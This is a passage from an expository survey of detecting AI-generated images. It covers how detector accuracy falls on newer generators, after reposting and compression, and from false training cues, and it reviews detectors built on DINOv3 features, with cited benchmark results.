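The RealGen results are therefore compatible with quite different changes in TV. The tuning may have removed real differences between generated and camera images, and the rise in Effort's score is some evidence that it did. The tuning may also have introduced new regularities that neither Effort nor GPT-5 measures. A detector trained on the new images could reveal regularities that another test with an old detector might miss.

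### Many images from one source

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* replies to Sadasivan and colleagues that evidence accumulates over several files. A detector can treat a batch of n independent files from the same source as a single observation. As n grows, the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated batches approaches 1, and the best detector's error shrinks roughly exponentially.

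In the grain example, 95% accuracy requires about 20 images when TV is 0.3 and about 530 when it is 0.05, based on a normal approximation. This is an increase by a factor of about 27, somewhat less than the factor of 36 from the rough 1/TV² rule.

Schnell explains that the two results are compatible because the bound limits what a detector can learn from a given observation, and a batch is a different observation from a single file. More evidence can't make the best possible detector worse, but whether its error falls towards zero depends on assumptions about how the files relate to one another.

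A detector sometimes has many files from the same source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* gives the example of a social media account with a long series of posts. For images, the source could be a seller with hundreds of product photographs or a website with a large picture archive. Cutting a single picture into pieces doesn't help, because the total variation distance (TV) for whole images already accounts for everything in the pieces.

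In an experiment in the same study, the AUC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two. An ideal detector could not improve that much. If its AUC on one text were 0.73, the TV between the sources could be at most 0.46. The TV between pairs of independent texts would then be at most 0.71, which limits the AUC to 0.96. Either the single-text classifier performed well below the best possible level, or the way the texts were paired made the test easier, so the extra evidence can explain only part of the gain.

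The files also have to be independent. Twenty pictures from one prompt may share the same light, subject and grain, so the twentieth adds little information. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.2, averaging the scores of 100 images is only about as informative as averaging five independent ones. The study's theory also requires more samples when they depend on one another. Another assumption is that the whole batch has a single source, which is false for an account that mixes photographs with generated images.

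The hardest assumption to meet is that the detector has accurate statistics for real images from the particular source. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution because it varies with the writer and the setting, and the same is true of photography. A photographer's real pictures could happen to have the same grain shares as the improved generator's: 25% low, 50% medium and 25% high. A detector that compares the photographer's account with the average for all cameras would then become more likely to label it as generated with each added picture, reaching a 95% chance after about 530 pictures.

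## Frozen detectors on new generators and reposted images

A detector can lose accuracy after its release even when nobody trains a generator to evade it. People start using generators that weren't in its training data, and platforms shrink and recompress the images it has to classify. It may also have learned a cue, such as the file format, that separated real from generated images only in its training set. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which of these caused the drop, so the most informative tests change one thing at a time.

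### The same subjects from a newer generator

Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026), in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, tested detectors on a new generator while changing almost nothing else. They took five existing image networks and trained a simple classifier on the output of each to tell human paintings from generated ones. The training set had 35,000 paintings, 35,000 images from an early latent diffusion model and 35,000 from Stable Diffusion 2.1, in ten styles. For the test, software described 10,000 other paintings in words, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made a new image from each description. The researchers fixed each detector's threshold before this test. Balanced accuracy, in the table, is the average of two rates: the share of generated images classified correctly and the share of real images classified correctly.

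| Network | Balanced accuracy, known generators | Balanced accuracy, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Generated images missed | Paintings wrongly flagged | AUC, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 78.3% | 43.2% | 0.2% | 0.966 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 76.4% | 44.4% | 2.7% | 0.926 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 95.2% | 71.6% | 52.6% | 4.3% | 0.880 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.4% | 71.2% | 53.8% | 3.7% | 0.878 |
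| ResNet-18 | 92.6% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 8.2% | 0.796 |

False alarms hardly changed, because the paintings came from the same collection. Almost all of the loss came from missed images, as in the earlier example with three levels of grain.

Much of that loss came from the frozen threshold. The best detector still had an AUC of 0.966. By the geometry behind the earlier ceiling on AUC, its true positive rate must exceed its false positive rate by at least 0.74 at some threshold, which would have given a balanced accuracy of at least 87%. Finding the best threshold requires labelled images from the new generator. But an operator could instead lower the threshold until the detector wrongly flagged, say, 2% of known paintings, which needs no generated images.

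The loss also depended on the style. On average, the five detectors caught 34% of the generated images in the realist style and 76% of those in the style of Japanese ukiyo-e prints. Stable Diffusion's ukiyo-e pictures were also the furthest from the human originals by a standard measure of the distance between image sets.

### Detectors used exactly as released

Many users download a detector and never adjust it. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods this way, in 23 released versions, with every threshold at 0.5. They drew samples from 12 datasets that together hold 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best method, Community-Forensics, averaged 75.0% accuracy (78.0% in a table that leaves out two of its versions). The worst average, 37.5%, came from a version of the 2019 detector by Wang,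 Zhang and colleagues.

The detectors did worst on recent commercial and open generators. Their average score was 18% on Adobe's Firefly 4, 19% on Google's Imagen 4, 21% on Flux Dev and 24% on Midjourney 7, compared with 87% on ProGAN and 73% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The average was below 50% for 64 of the 291 generators.

Ren and colleagues describe their samples as balanced, but a detector that flagged nothing would score 50% on a balanced sample. The figures for individual generators are therefore probably the share of generated images detected. The same may be true of some whole datasets. The detector SAFE scored 99.8% on one dataset and 3.2% on another, which suggests that the second contained few or no real images. If so, the overall averages mix accuracy with detection rates and understate the importance of false alarms.

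The ranking of the detectors varied widely between datasets. A rank correlation of 1 means that two datasets put the detectors in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Across pairs of datasets, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52, and some detectors moved by as many as 18 places. Community-Forensics came first on eight of the twelve datasets, though one of the twelve comes from the same project as the detector. PatchCraft came first on GenImage. The GenImage ranking had a correlation of only about 0.23 with the ranking on a collection that includes Firefly 4 and Midjourney 7, so GenImage is a poor guide to which detector will recognise recent pictures.

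Differences in training data explain part of this. Ren and colleagues tested three versions of a detector called AIDE with the same architecture but trained on different generators. All three scored above 98% on GenImage, but their scores differed by about 50 points on the collection with newer generators.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, removed that difference by retraining 11 detectors on the same images from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their benchmark, AIGIBench, has 25 test sets and reports accuracy on real and generated images separately. A plain ResNet-50 detected 98.1% of ProGAN's images but only 2.0% of those from R3GAN, a more recent GAN, while correctly classifying 95.1% of the real photographs. It labelled nearly every image in the R3GAN test as real, so its overall accuracy there was about 49%, close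 to what guessing would achieve.

Two other detectors with the same training, AIDE and SAFE, caught 99.0% and 91.2% of R3GAN's images, so a new generator doesn't defeat every detector. But none of the 11 detectors caught more than 27.3% of the images from FaceSwap, a program that replaces only the face in a real photograph.

### What reposting does to a picture

Platforms usually shrink a picture to save space, which mixes neighbouring pixels. In the earlier example of upsampling, a flat grey row came out as 100, 80, 100, 80. Halving its width by averaging pairs of pixels gives 90, 90, which removes the ripple. Coarser patterns remain, but their spacing shrinks with the picture. A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels repeats every 6 at three quarters of the original width, so a detector that looks only for a period of 8 will miss it.

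Within each 8-by-8 block of pixels, JPEG compression rounds the strength of every wave to a multiple of some step. The steps are usually larger for fine detail, which people notice less. If the step is 30, compression rounds a wave with a strength of 12 to zero. Real photographs lose detail in the same way, so compression can remove a difference between real and generated images as well as a trace from either group.

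In AIGIBench, most detectors still recognised real images after compression, resizing or added noise, but they caught far fewer generated ones. Reposting a generated picture several times therefore makes it more likely to pass as real.

A competition measured the effect on detectors whose developers had prepared for it. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, used 108,750 real images and 185,750 generated ones from 42 generators. They wrote the prompts from descriptions of real images and matched the two groups in size, shape and JPEG quality, so that a detector could not succeed by recognising the subject or the file type. Half of the test images went through one to five random alterations. The competition used 36 types, including blur, noise and compression.

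The winning team, MICV from Ant Group, had an average AUC of 0.9974 on unaltered images and 0.9723 on altered ones. This means the chance of rating a random real image as more likely to be fake than a random generated one rose more than tenfold, from 0.26% to 2.77%. Another team, Shallow Real, did almost as well on unaltered images, with 0.9953, but fell to 0.8336 on altered ones. A detector's score on unaltered images is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on reposted ones.

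The organisers kept most of the best open generators and all the commercial ones out of the official training data. But the winners added images from commercial generators, including Seedream, GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro, so their result doesn't measure performance on wholly unfamiliar generators. The competition also scored detectors only by AUC, and these detectors could have lost more accuracy with a frozen threshold, as happened with the paintings.

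Some types of image processing hurt detection much more than others. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *WildFakeToolBench* that a typical operation made a detector miss between 3% and 23% of the generated images it had previously caught, depending on the detector, while the most damaging operation made it miss between 25% and 100%.

### Detectors that learned the file format

A detector can also fail on reposted pictures because it has learned to use compression as a cue. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that the real photographs in GenImage were JPEG files of many sizes. The generated images were PNG files, which lose no detail, and each generator produced a single size. A network trained to separate the two groups could therefore do well by recognising JPEG compression.

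When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated images, detectors trained on GenImage classified many of them as real, even at a JPEG quality of 95, which is very mild compression. Compression might have destroyed traces left by the generator, so they also compressed real photographs of faces from a collection of uncompressed files. These photographs had no such traces, yet compression still made the detector more likely to classify them as real.

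| Version of the real photographs | Correctly recognised as real |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 80.5% |
| JPEG quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG quality 60 | 100% |

Image size was a second false cue. The network resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and can detect how much each one was resized. A typical GenImage photograph is about 450 pixels wide and loses half its width, while a 256-pixel generated image hardly changes. A detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images recognised most photographs as real but often failed on very small ones. One trained on Midjourney's much larger images did worse on large photographs.

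Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on real and generated images with the same JPEG quality and similar sizes. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across GenImage's eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a newer network, Swin-T. The false cues had lowered accuracy where the test images didn't share them. They had inflated it for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, a generator with the same output size, where accuracy fell by about 7 points with the new training set.

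Matching the compression also separates the effect of the false cue from the real damage that compression does. On test images compressed at quality 95, detectors trained on the original GenImage averaged 53.9%, while those trained with matched compression averaged 67.2%. At quality 60, the detectors trained with matched compression fell to 55.1%. They could no longer use the file format as a cue, so this 12-point drop reflects the damage heavy compression does to the picture.

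Many other collections had the same flaw. In the collection Wang, Zhang and colleagues built in 2019, most of the real photographs were JPEG-compressed and the generated images were not. Randomly compressing images during training had improved their detector, and Grommelt and colleagues suspect this was partly because it made the two groups more alike. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) also reports that some detectors' results depend on whether the real test images are compressed.

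GenImage was also the easiest of the 12 datasets that Ren and colleagues used, with an average accuracy of 80%. Some of the gap between GenImage and harder collections may therefore come from the loss of a false cue rather than from better generators. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses fairer tests, with a version of GenImage in which real and generated images have similar compression and another collection in which neither are compressed.

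A common way to avoid false cues in training is to make each fake from a real photograph, as *Déjà VAE* does with an autoencoder. The copy has the same subject, size and format, so the network has to learn the traces of the processing. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, point out that the network then learns only one kind of trace. Their detector trained on autoencoder copies did better on diffusion images, while one trained on copies restored by a GAN did better on GAN images. Training a single detector on both kinds of copy didn't reliably combine these strengths.

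### Video and audio from social media

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested detectors on files that people had found suspicious. In 2024 they collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from social media and from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. The files came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Published detectors that had done very well on their original test sets did little better than chance.

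| Medium | AUC of three detectors, original tests | The same detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.82 |
| Audio | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.43 to 0.58 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Images | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.56 | 0.56 to 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the scores of the three video detectors give an average fall of about 41%. These percentages understate the loss. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector whose AUC falls 48%, from 1.00 to 0.52, has lost almost all its ability to tell real media from fake.

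New generators account for only part of the fall. Users submitted files that they could not easily judge themselves, so the collection was unusually hard. In some video clips, only one of several faces was fake, or the fake part wasn't a face at all. Even after further training, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate when there was music in the background. The clearest evidence that new generators reduce accuracy comes from video. Two unmodified detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on clips that looked like diffusion-model output than on other clips, and further training on similar clips reduced the gap to 5.4%.

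The best commercial detectors were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio figure is probably too high, because when a recording's source was unclear, the team labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. The labels therefore partly depended on the kind of product being tested.

A newer study, *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), follows images used in misinformation from 2023 to 2025 and also finds a large decline, but it doesn't update the results for video and audio.

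### How fast accuracy falls

*The Synthetic Media Shift* comes closest to measuring how detection declines over calendar time. It groups images into six-month periods and finds that detection performance fell by roughly 16% to 36%, depending on the detector, between early 2023 and late 2025, while the false positive rate stayed fairly stable. Averaged over the 30 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods, the decline is about 0.5% to 1.2% a month.

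That average can't serve as a general rate. The images people shared in late 2025 differed from those of early 2023 in subject and style as well as in generator. Some of the systems tested were general-purpose models that may have been trained on some of the images, which would have raised their scores.

*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) estimates the decline per release instead. It measures how far a detector's AUC exceeds 0.5 on the next generator in a sequence, and how much of that excess remains on the one after. On average, 54% remained. If the same fraction survives each further step, then

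AUC after k further steps = 0.5 + (AUC on the next generator − 0.5) · 0.54^k

A detector with an AUC of 0.80 on the next generator would fall to 0.66 on the one after that and 0.59 on the third. In this setting, even the best training strategy fell to chance within three steps. But the estimate comes from comparing only the first two steps, and the steps follow the order in which a small number of datasets came out, so it can't be converted into a number of months.

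*AI-GenBench* (2025) offers a more systematic test, with 36 generators split by release order into nine groups of four. Researchers train a detector on all the groups up to some point, test it on the next group, then add that group to the training data and repeat. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) adopts this design because testing on unfamiliar generators doesn't show much about how a detector will handle future ones if the unfamiliar generators are older than those in the training set. Each group covers a fixed number of generators rather than months, so this test also measures decline per release.

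In the most recent results, some detectors decline much more slowly. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) trains five detectors on the same data and tests them on 33 generators, 14 of them released after December 2024. Its own detector, FOX, had an average AUC of 0.934 on those 14, which include GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0. The published averages imply about 0.98 on the 19 older generators. Another detector's AUC fell by about 0.10. A third detector, SPAI, didn't decline, but it was the weakest of the five, at about 0.82 on both groups.

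A trend by release date can also reflect the detectors' training data. Ren and colleagues found that average accuracy fell from about 79% on generators from 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those from 2024, but many of their detectors were trained on images from ProGAN or early versions of Stable Diffusion. With text, the trend can even go the other way. *LLMTrace* (2025) reports that one detector's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 for each year later a language model was released, probably because the detector's training set contained plenty of text from recent models and little from small, older ones.

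None of these studies gives a clean monthly rate of decline. To measure one, researchers would have to freeze a detector and its threshold, then test it on every important generator as it came out, using the same prompts, image sizes and compression.

### What retraining recovers

The last column of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 table gives the results after Chandra and colleagues trained the detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. Training on about 34 hours of audio raised all three audio detectors from around chance to an AUC of at least 0.88. Training on about 27 hours of video substantially improved two of the three video detectors. Only one of the three image detectors improved much after training on roughly 1,200 images, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. The test files came from the same year and sources as the new training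 files, so these gains may not carry over to the next year's generators.

Training on more images doesn't necessarily help a detector if they come from old generators. Amanzadi, Dehghanian and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Generalization in Visual Domains*, retrained five published detectors on 60,000 images with varied subjects, half of them real and half from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Retraining changed average accuracy on three test collections by between −1.4 and +4.6 percentage points. One retrained detector, SSP, reached 93% on GenImage but only 60% on Chameleon, a collection of highly realistic images. Amanzadi and colleagues argue that unfamiliar subjects cause part of such gaps, but the collections also use different generators.

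These studies don't vary the number of new examples, so they can't show how many a detector needs. That number probably depends on how similar the new generator is to the old ones. The competition winners used far more data than either study. MICV trained on millions of images, including examples from recent commercial generators, in about eight hours on 32 high-end GPUs. The runner-up, Ant International, used about a million images and two networks with 7 billion parameters each. Its detector processes 2.21 images per second on one of these GPUs, or about 190,000 a day, which is slow for a large platform.

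Collecting the new images may be a bigger obstacle than the computation. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, which describes a company's system for automating detector updates, reports that most updating is still manual and happens when somebody releases a new dataset, runs a competition or decides to retrain. Until then, a detector may not have been trained on any images from the generators its users are most likely to encounter.

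## A detector trained on one 2022 generator that recognises later ones

A detector that could recognise generators it had never seen would need much less retraining. The best evidence that this is possible comes from Cozzolino and colleagues, who in August 2026 reported on detectors trained on images from a single generator, the 2022 model Stable Diffusion 1.4. The best of these detectors separated real photographs almost perfectly from the output of generators released as late as January 2026.

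### A linear classifier on an unchanged network

The detectors start from a vision foundation model, a large network trained on a huge collection of images for general use rather than for detecting generated images. CLIP and its successors learned to match images with captions. DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, learned, without captions, to produce similar numerical descriptions of different views of the same picture.

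Such a network turns an image into a long list of numbers, called features. Cozzolino and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature f by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

The classifier learned the weights and the constant b from 162,000 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and as many real ones, all from a version of GenImage corrected for bias. A linear classifier can't construct new features, so whatever separates the two groups must already be in the network's description of an image.

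The real test images came from RAISE, a separate collection of camera photographs, which made it harder for the classifier to succeed by recognising its training collection. The table gives the AUC for each generator. The largest DINOv3 model has 7 billion parameters. The last column is for a DINOv3 version tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights and adds small trainable corrections.

| Generator | OpenCLIP | DINOv3, large | DINOv3, largest | DINOv3, lightly tuned |
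|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (used in training) | 0.896 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.762 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| SDXL | 0.727 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.879 | 0.811 | 0.962 | 0.987 |
| Flux | 0.847 | 0.961 | 0.996 | 0.992 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.950 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Firefly | 0.895 | 0.769 | 0.922 | 0.974 |
| Midjourney | 0.777 | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
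| Scale-RAE | 0.916 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| PixelDiT | 0.836 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.941 | 0.988 | 0.995 |

The results for PixelDiT and Scale-RAE are the most surprising. PixelDiT has no autoencoder and Scale-RAE has an unusual one, so the classifier can't be relying only on traces of Stable Diffusion's decoder. Both generators came out after DINOv3, so its training data can't have included their images.

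Firefly was the hardest generator for every version of DINOv3. The largest version scored a random Firefly image below a random photograph 7.8% of the time, compared with an average of 1.2% across generators. Model size mattered a great deal. On Firefly and Stable Diffusion 3, the smaller DINOv3-Large did worse than OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

The largest model's accuracy changed little when Cozzolino and colleagues resized the images or compressed them to a JPEG quality of 55. Strong blur or noise made it miss many more generated images, but it still rarely flagged real ones.

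The DINOv3 detector also rarely flagged real photographs that had passed through Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder. It correctly recognised 95.5% of them as real, compared with 97.9% before the pass. In the inpainting tests described earlier, the 2023 detector by Corvi and colleagues flagged 91% of such copies. The DINOv3 detector must therefore rely on something other than the decoder's trace.

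### Regenerated copies of real photographs

To find out what that is, Cozzolino and colleagues needed generated images that matched real ones in subject and composition. They made these images by diffusion inversion, which runs a generator backwards from a photograph towards noise and then forwards again.

This works with a sampling method called DDIM, which adds no random noise along the way, so the same starting noise always produces the same picture. At each step, the network predicts the noise ε in the current image x. The program uses the prediction to estimate the clean image x̂, then mixes x̂ and ε in the proportions for the next noise level:

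x̂ = (x − √β · ε) / √(1 − β)

x′ = √(1 − β′) · x̂ + √β′ · ε

β is the current noise level and β′ is the next one, which is lower than β during generation and higher during inversion. Inversion is approximate because an exact reversal would need the noise prediction for x′, which the program hasn't computed yet.

Cozzolino and colleagues used inversion to copy 1,000 photographs with two generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. They stopped the inversion at various depths, from 0, where the image only passes through the autoencoder, to 1, which leaves almost nothing but noise. The copies stayed nearly as similar to the originals up to a depth of about 0.5, but the detector's average score rose steeply well before that, passing a score of 0.5 at shallow depths. The copies showed the same scenes as the originals, so the detector can't have been responding to implausible content.

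The detector might have been responding to damage from the inversion. Cozzolino and colleagues consider this unlikely because its training data contained no regenerated images, but a detector can also react to damage that resembles something it learned. Their other tests are more convincing. Neither the autoencoder alone nor blur, compression and added noise made the detector flag many real photographs, so a general loss of quality is not enough to raise the score.

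### Swapping low and high frequencies

The near-identical copies also made it possible to test which frequencies matter to the detector. At low frequencies, a picture's content is far stronger than any trace of a generator, so filtering one image can't separate the two. But a photograph and its regenerated copy have nearly the same content, so Cozzolino and colleagues combined the low frequencies of one with the high frequencies of the other and varied the cutoff between them. They used copies made at a depth of 0.4 that the detector had recognised as generated.

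The low frequencies largely determined the result. An image that combined the copy's frequencies below a cutoff with the photograph's frequencies above it scored as generated once the cutoff was high enough, and the score stopped rising at a cutoff of about 0.25. When the sources were swapped, taking only the frequencies below 0.05 from the photograph was enough to change the result from generated to real. In cycles per pixel, the usual unit, those are waves at least 20 pixels long. MetaCLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, and the tuned version of DINOv3 behaved similarly.

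Part of this result may come from the detector shrinking every image to 224 by 224 pixels. The photographs in this experiment were 512 by 512, so waves shorter than about 4.6 of the original pixels are lost, and frequencies above about 0.22 could hardly have affected the score. This could explain why the score levelled off near 0.25, but not why waves longer than 20 pixels mattered so much.

*Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) had already suggested that the features DINOv3 uses to separate real images from fake ones lie more in broad, low-frequency structure than in local flaws. This would also explain why the detector withstands compression and resizing, which mainly remove fine detail, including the high-frequency peaks that upsampling leaves.

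### Effective dimensionality

The third experiment measured how much the regenerated images vary. Cozzolino and colleagues cut the latents, the compressed codes from which the decoder builds the pixels, into small blocks and calculated the directions in which the blocks differed from one another. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variance along these directions, the effective dimensionality is

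ED = exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

If four directions each have a share of 0.25, the sum −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ is ln 4, so the effective dimensionality is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is about 0.94 and the effective dimensionality is about 2.6. The blocks still vary in four directions, but most of the variation is along one of them.

For both generators, effective dimensionality fell as the inversion went deeper, reached a minimum at a depth of about 0.75, then rose again but stayed below its value for the original photographs. The average variance of the blocks also fell. This is a separate finding, because halving the variance in every direction would leave effective dimensionality unchanged. Cozzolino and colleagues conclude that the generators don't reproduce the full variability of real images.

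The detector may respond to this loss of variability, but the experiment doesn't show that it does, because it measured the latents rather than the features the classifier uses. Effective dimensionality also partly recovers at great depths, where the regenerated images differ most from the originals, so it can't be a simple measure of how far generation has changed a picture.

It is also unclear why diffusion would leave a low-frequency trace. A known mismatch between training and generation can't explain the trace in the regenerated copies. Training never turns an image into completely pure noise, although generation starts from pure noise, but regeneration starts from an inverted photograph. The analysis of causes also covers only two early versions of Stable Diffusion, and Cozzolino and colleagues say they don't yet know whether the detector recognises PixelDiT by the same cues.

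### Generated images in DINOv3's own training data

DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion web images, which probably included many generated ones. It may therefore have learned to distinguish them from photographs before anyone trained a classifier on it. Zhou, He and colleagues favour this explanation in *Simplicity Prevails* (2026). They compared the usual DINOv3 with a version trained only on satellite images. On the Chameleon collection of web images, a linear classifier using the usual version caught 89.5% of the generated images, and one using the satellite version caught 12.1%.

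The comparison can't isolate the effect of generated images, because the satellite version was also trained without ordinary photographs of people, rooms or animals, and on less than a third as many images overall. A better test would train DINOv3 on the same web collection without the generated images, but Zhou and colleagues say this was not feasible for them.

Evidence for the role of training data is clearer for models trained with captions. Two recent models, MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, place generated pictures close to the phrase "AI generated", whereas the original CLIP places them closer to words such as "portrait". *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that starting the classifier from Perception Encoder's own encoding of "AI generated" and "a real photo" raised its average on nine sets of web images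 from 84.8% to 92.9%.

It can also fail on unfamiliar photographs. *Brought a Gun to a Knife Fight* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) tested the models on Midjourney images posted after the models were trained and on private photographs of a campus. Perception Encoder detected 91.7% of the generated images but wrongly flagged 55.6% of the photographs, and MetaCLIP 2 wrongly flagged 72.6% of them. DINOv3 detected 91.4% of the generated images and wrongly flagged only 2.5% of the photographs. DINOv3 can therefore classify images it wasn't trained on, though earlier generated images in its training data may have helped it.

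### Tests on images from the web

In the 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on DINOv3 features, using GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, and tested it on four collections from social media and online art communities. It caught 89.5% to 97.5% of the generated images and wrongly flagged 5% to 7% of the real ones. Its average accuracy was 94.0%, compared with 85.0% for DDA, the best specialised detector, and 52% to 64% for the others.

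*Déjà VAE* tests detectors at fixed false positive rates. One of them, *SimLBR* (2026), adds a small neural network to the large DINOv3 model and is also trained on 162,000 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real images, *SimLBR* caught 85.3% of the generated images in GenImage and 84.0% of those in Chameleon. At 1%, it caught 74.2% and 75.6%.

Firefly was again a weak point. In a separate collection, *SimLBR* caught only 40.4% of Firefly's images at a 5% false positive rate.

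The Chameleon results are somewhat too favourable. *Déjà VAE* reports that all 14,863 real images in the collection are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is. When the researcher gave the generated images the same sizes and compression as the real ones, *SimLBR*'s detection rate fell from 84.0% to 75.8%. According to a control test, only 2.4 points of this loss came from removing the size cue and the cropping this required. The other 5.8 came from the extra resizing and compression, so even one more round of ordinary processing made detection noticeably worse.

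### Dependence on the training images

How well a classifier on DINOv3 generalises depends on its training set. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* trained a classifier on XPlainVerse, a collection of AI-edited photographs, without changing DINOv3. The classifier's AUC was 0.988 on five generators in GenImage but 0.799 on Chameleon.

The choice of training images also affects false alarms. *SSAFE* (2026) used recent smartphone photographs and pictures from stock photography sites to test detectors built on unchanged vision models. A detector trained on 50,000 images covering 35 generation methods flagged 70.3% of the real images as generated. One trained on 10,000 selected images from only eight methods flagged 1.7%, while still catching 94.4% of the generated images on average. Covering more generators therefore doesn't guarantee a better detector.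 *SimLBR* assumes that real images stay fairly similar from one collection to another, and changes in phone cameras could undermine that assumption.

Results differ on whether tuning DINOv3 itself helps. Light tuning raised the average AUC in tests by Cozzolino and colleagues. But when Zhou and colleagues tuned it with LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images, accuracy on Chameleon fell from 91.4% to 80.3% with a small correction and to 71.8% with a larger one. They think the tuning overwrote the network's general knowledge with details of one generator.

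The results with XPlainVerse suggest that it matters when tuning stops. Tuning for a full pass through the data lowered the AUC on GenImage from 0.988 to 0.976. When researchers instead chose the stopping point by testing on Chameleon, the AUC rose to 0.997. Testing on more images from the training collection led to a stopping point with an AUC of 0.950, so a developer needs images from elsewhere to know when to stop.

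### Reposted, rephotographed and edited images

Reposting images on social media reduces detection more than laboratory compression tests suggest. Zhou and colleagues found that their DINOv3 detector caught 93.0% of generated images in their original form, 71.2% after transfer through social media and 64.7% after someone photographed them from a screen or print. It still classified at least 95% of real images correctly in each case. Two older detectors, NPR and SAFE, caught fewer than 1% of the generated images after social media transfer.

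The detector did not lead on every set of new generators either. On nine recent models, including GPT-4o and Nano Banana, it averaged 86.4%, while MetaCLIP 2 averaged 90.7%.

Small edits were even harder to detect. In photographs with one region replaced by a diffusion model, the DINOv3 detector detected between 45.0% and 61.3% of the edits, depending on the editing tool. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifier receives a summary of the whole picture, in which the unedited area dominates. Effort, the specialised detector from the RealGen tests, detected between 76.7% and 80.1%.

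The same DINOv3 detector flagged at most 7.9% of real photographs that had only passed through an autoencoder. This is an advantage for detecting invented scenes, because these copies still show what the camera recorded, though Zhou and colleagues count it as a limitation.

### Why other detectors do worse

Many detectors that do poorly on new generators rely on fine detail that varies between generators and often disappears when an image is reposted. Others use older foundation models, such as the original CLIP, from 2021, or DINOv2. DINOv2 averaged 63.6% on the four web collections where its successor, DINOv3, reached 94.0%.

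A better foundation model doesn't improve every detector. When Zhou and colleagues rebuilt DDA on DINOv3, its accuracy on Chameleon fell from 82.4% to 75.1%, compared with 91.4% for the simple linear classifier. DDA's added complexity apparently kept it from making full use of DINOv3's features.

The very low scores in *REALIS* also come from different detectors, and its main comparison included no linear classifier on DINOv3. On its hardest set of altered images, the best ready-made specialised detector had an AUC of 0.550. After retraining on the collection, the best result was 0.752, from UFD, which uses CLIP features. UFD had been slightly behind several detectors on unaltered images from the same set, so Gushchin and colleagues' results support the view that foundation models retain useful information after processing.

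DINOv3 alone doesn't guarantee robustness. The two leading teams in the 2026 detection competition built on it, but they retrained the whole network on large collections of heavily altered images. Gushchin and colleagues report that Shallow Real, the team that did much worse on altered images, also used DINOv3 but tuned a smaller version with LoRA.

None of these tests used a generator trained to fool a DINOv3 detector. The nearest evidence comes from RealGen, a generator trained to fool other detectors. That training also made its images harder for Effort, a CLIP-based detector, to recognise. The high scores across ten generators don't show how well a DINOv3 detector would withstand such training, because the developers of those generators had no known reason to remove the traces the detector uses.

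## SynthID and watermarks added by the generator

Developers have no reason to preserve a generator's tells. They add watermarks on purpose, so a watermark need not weaken as the generator improves.

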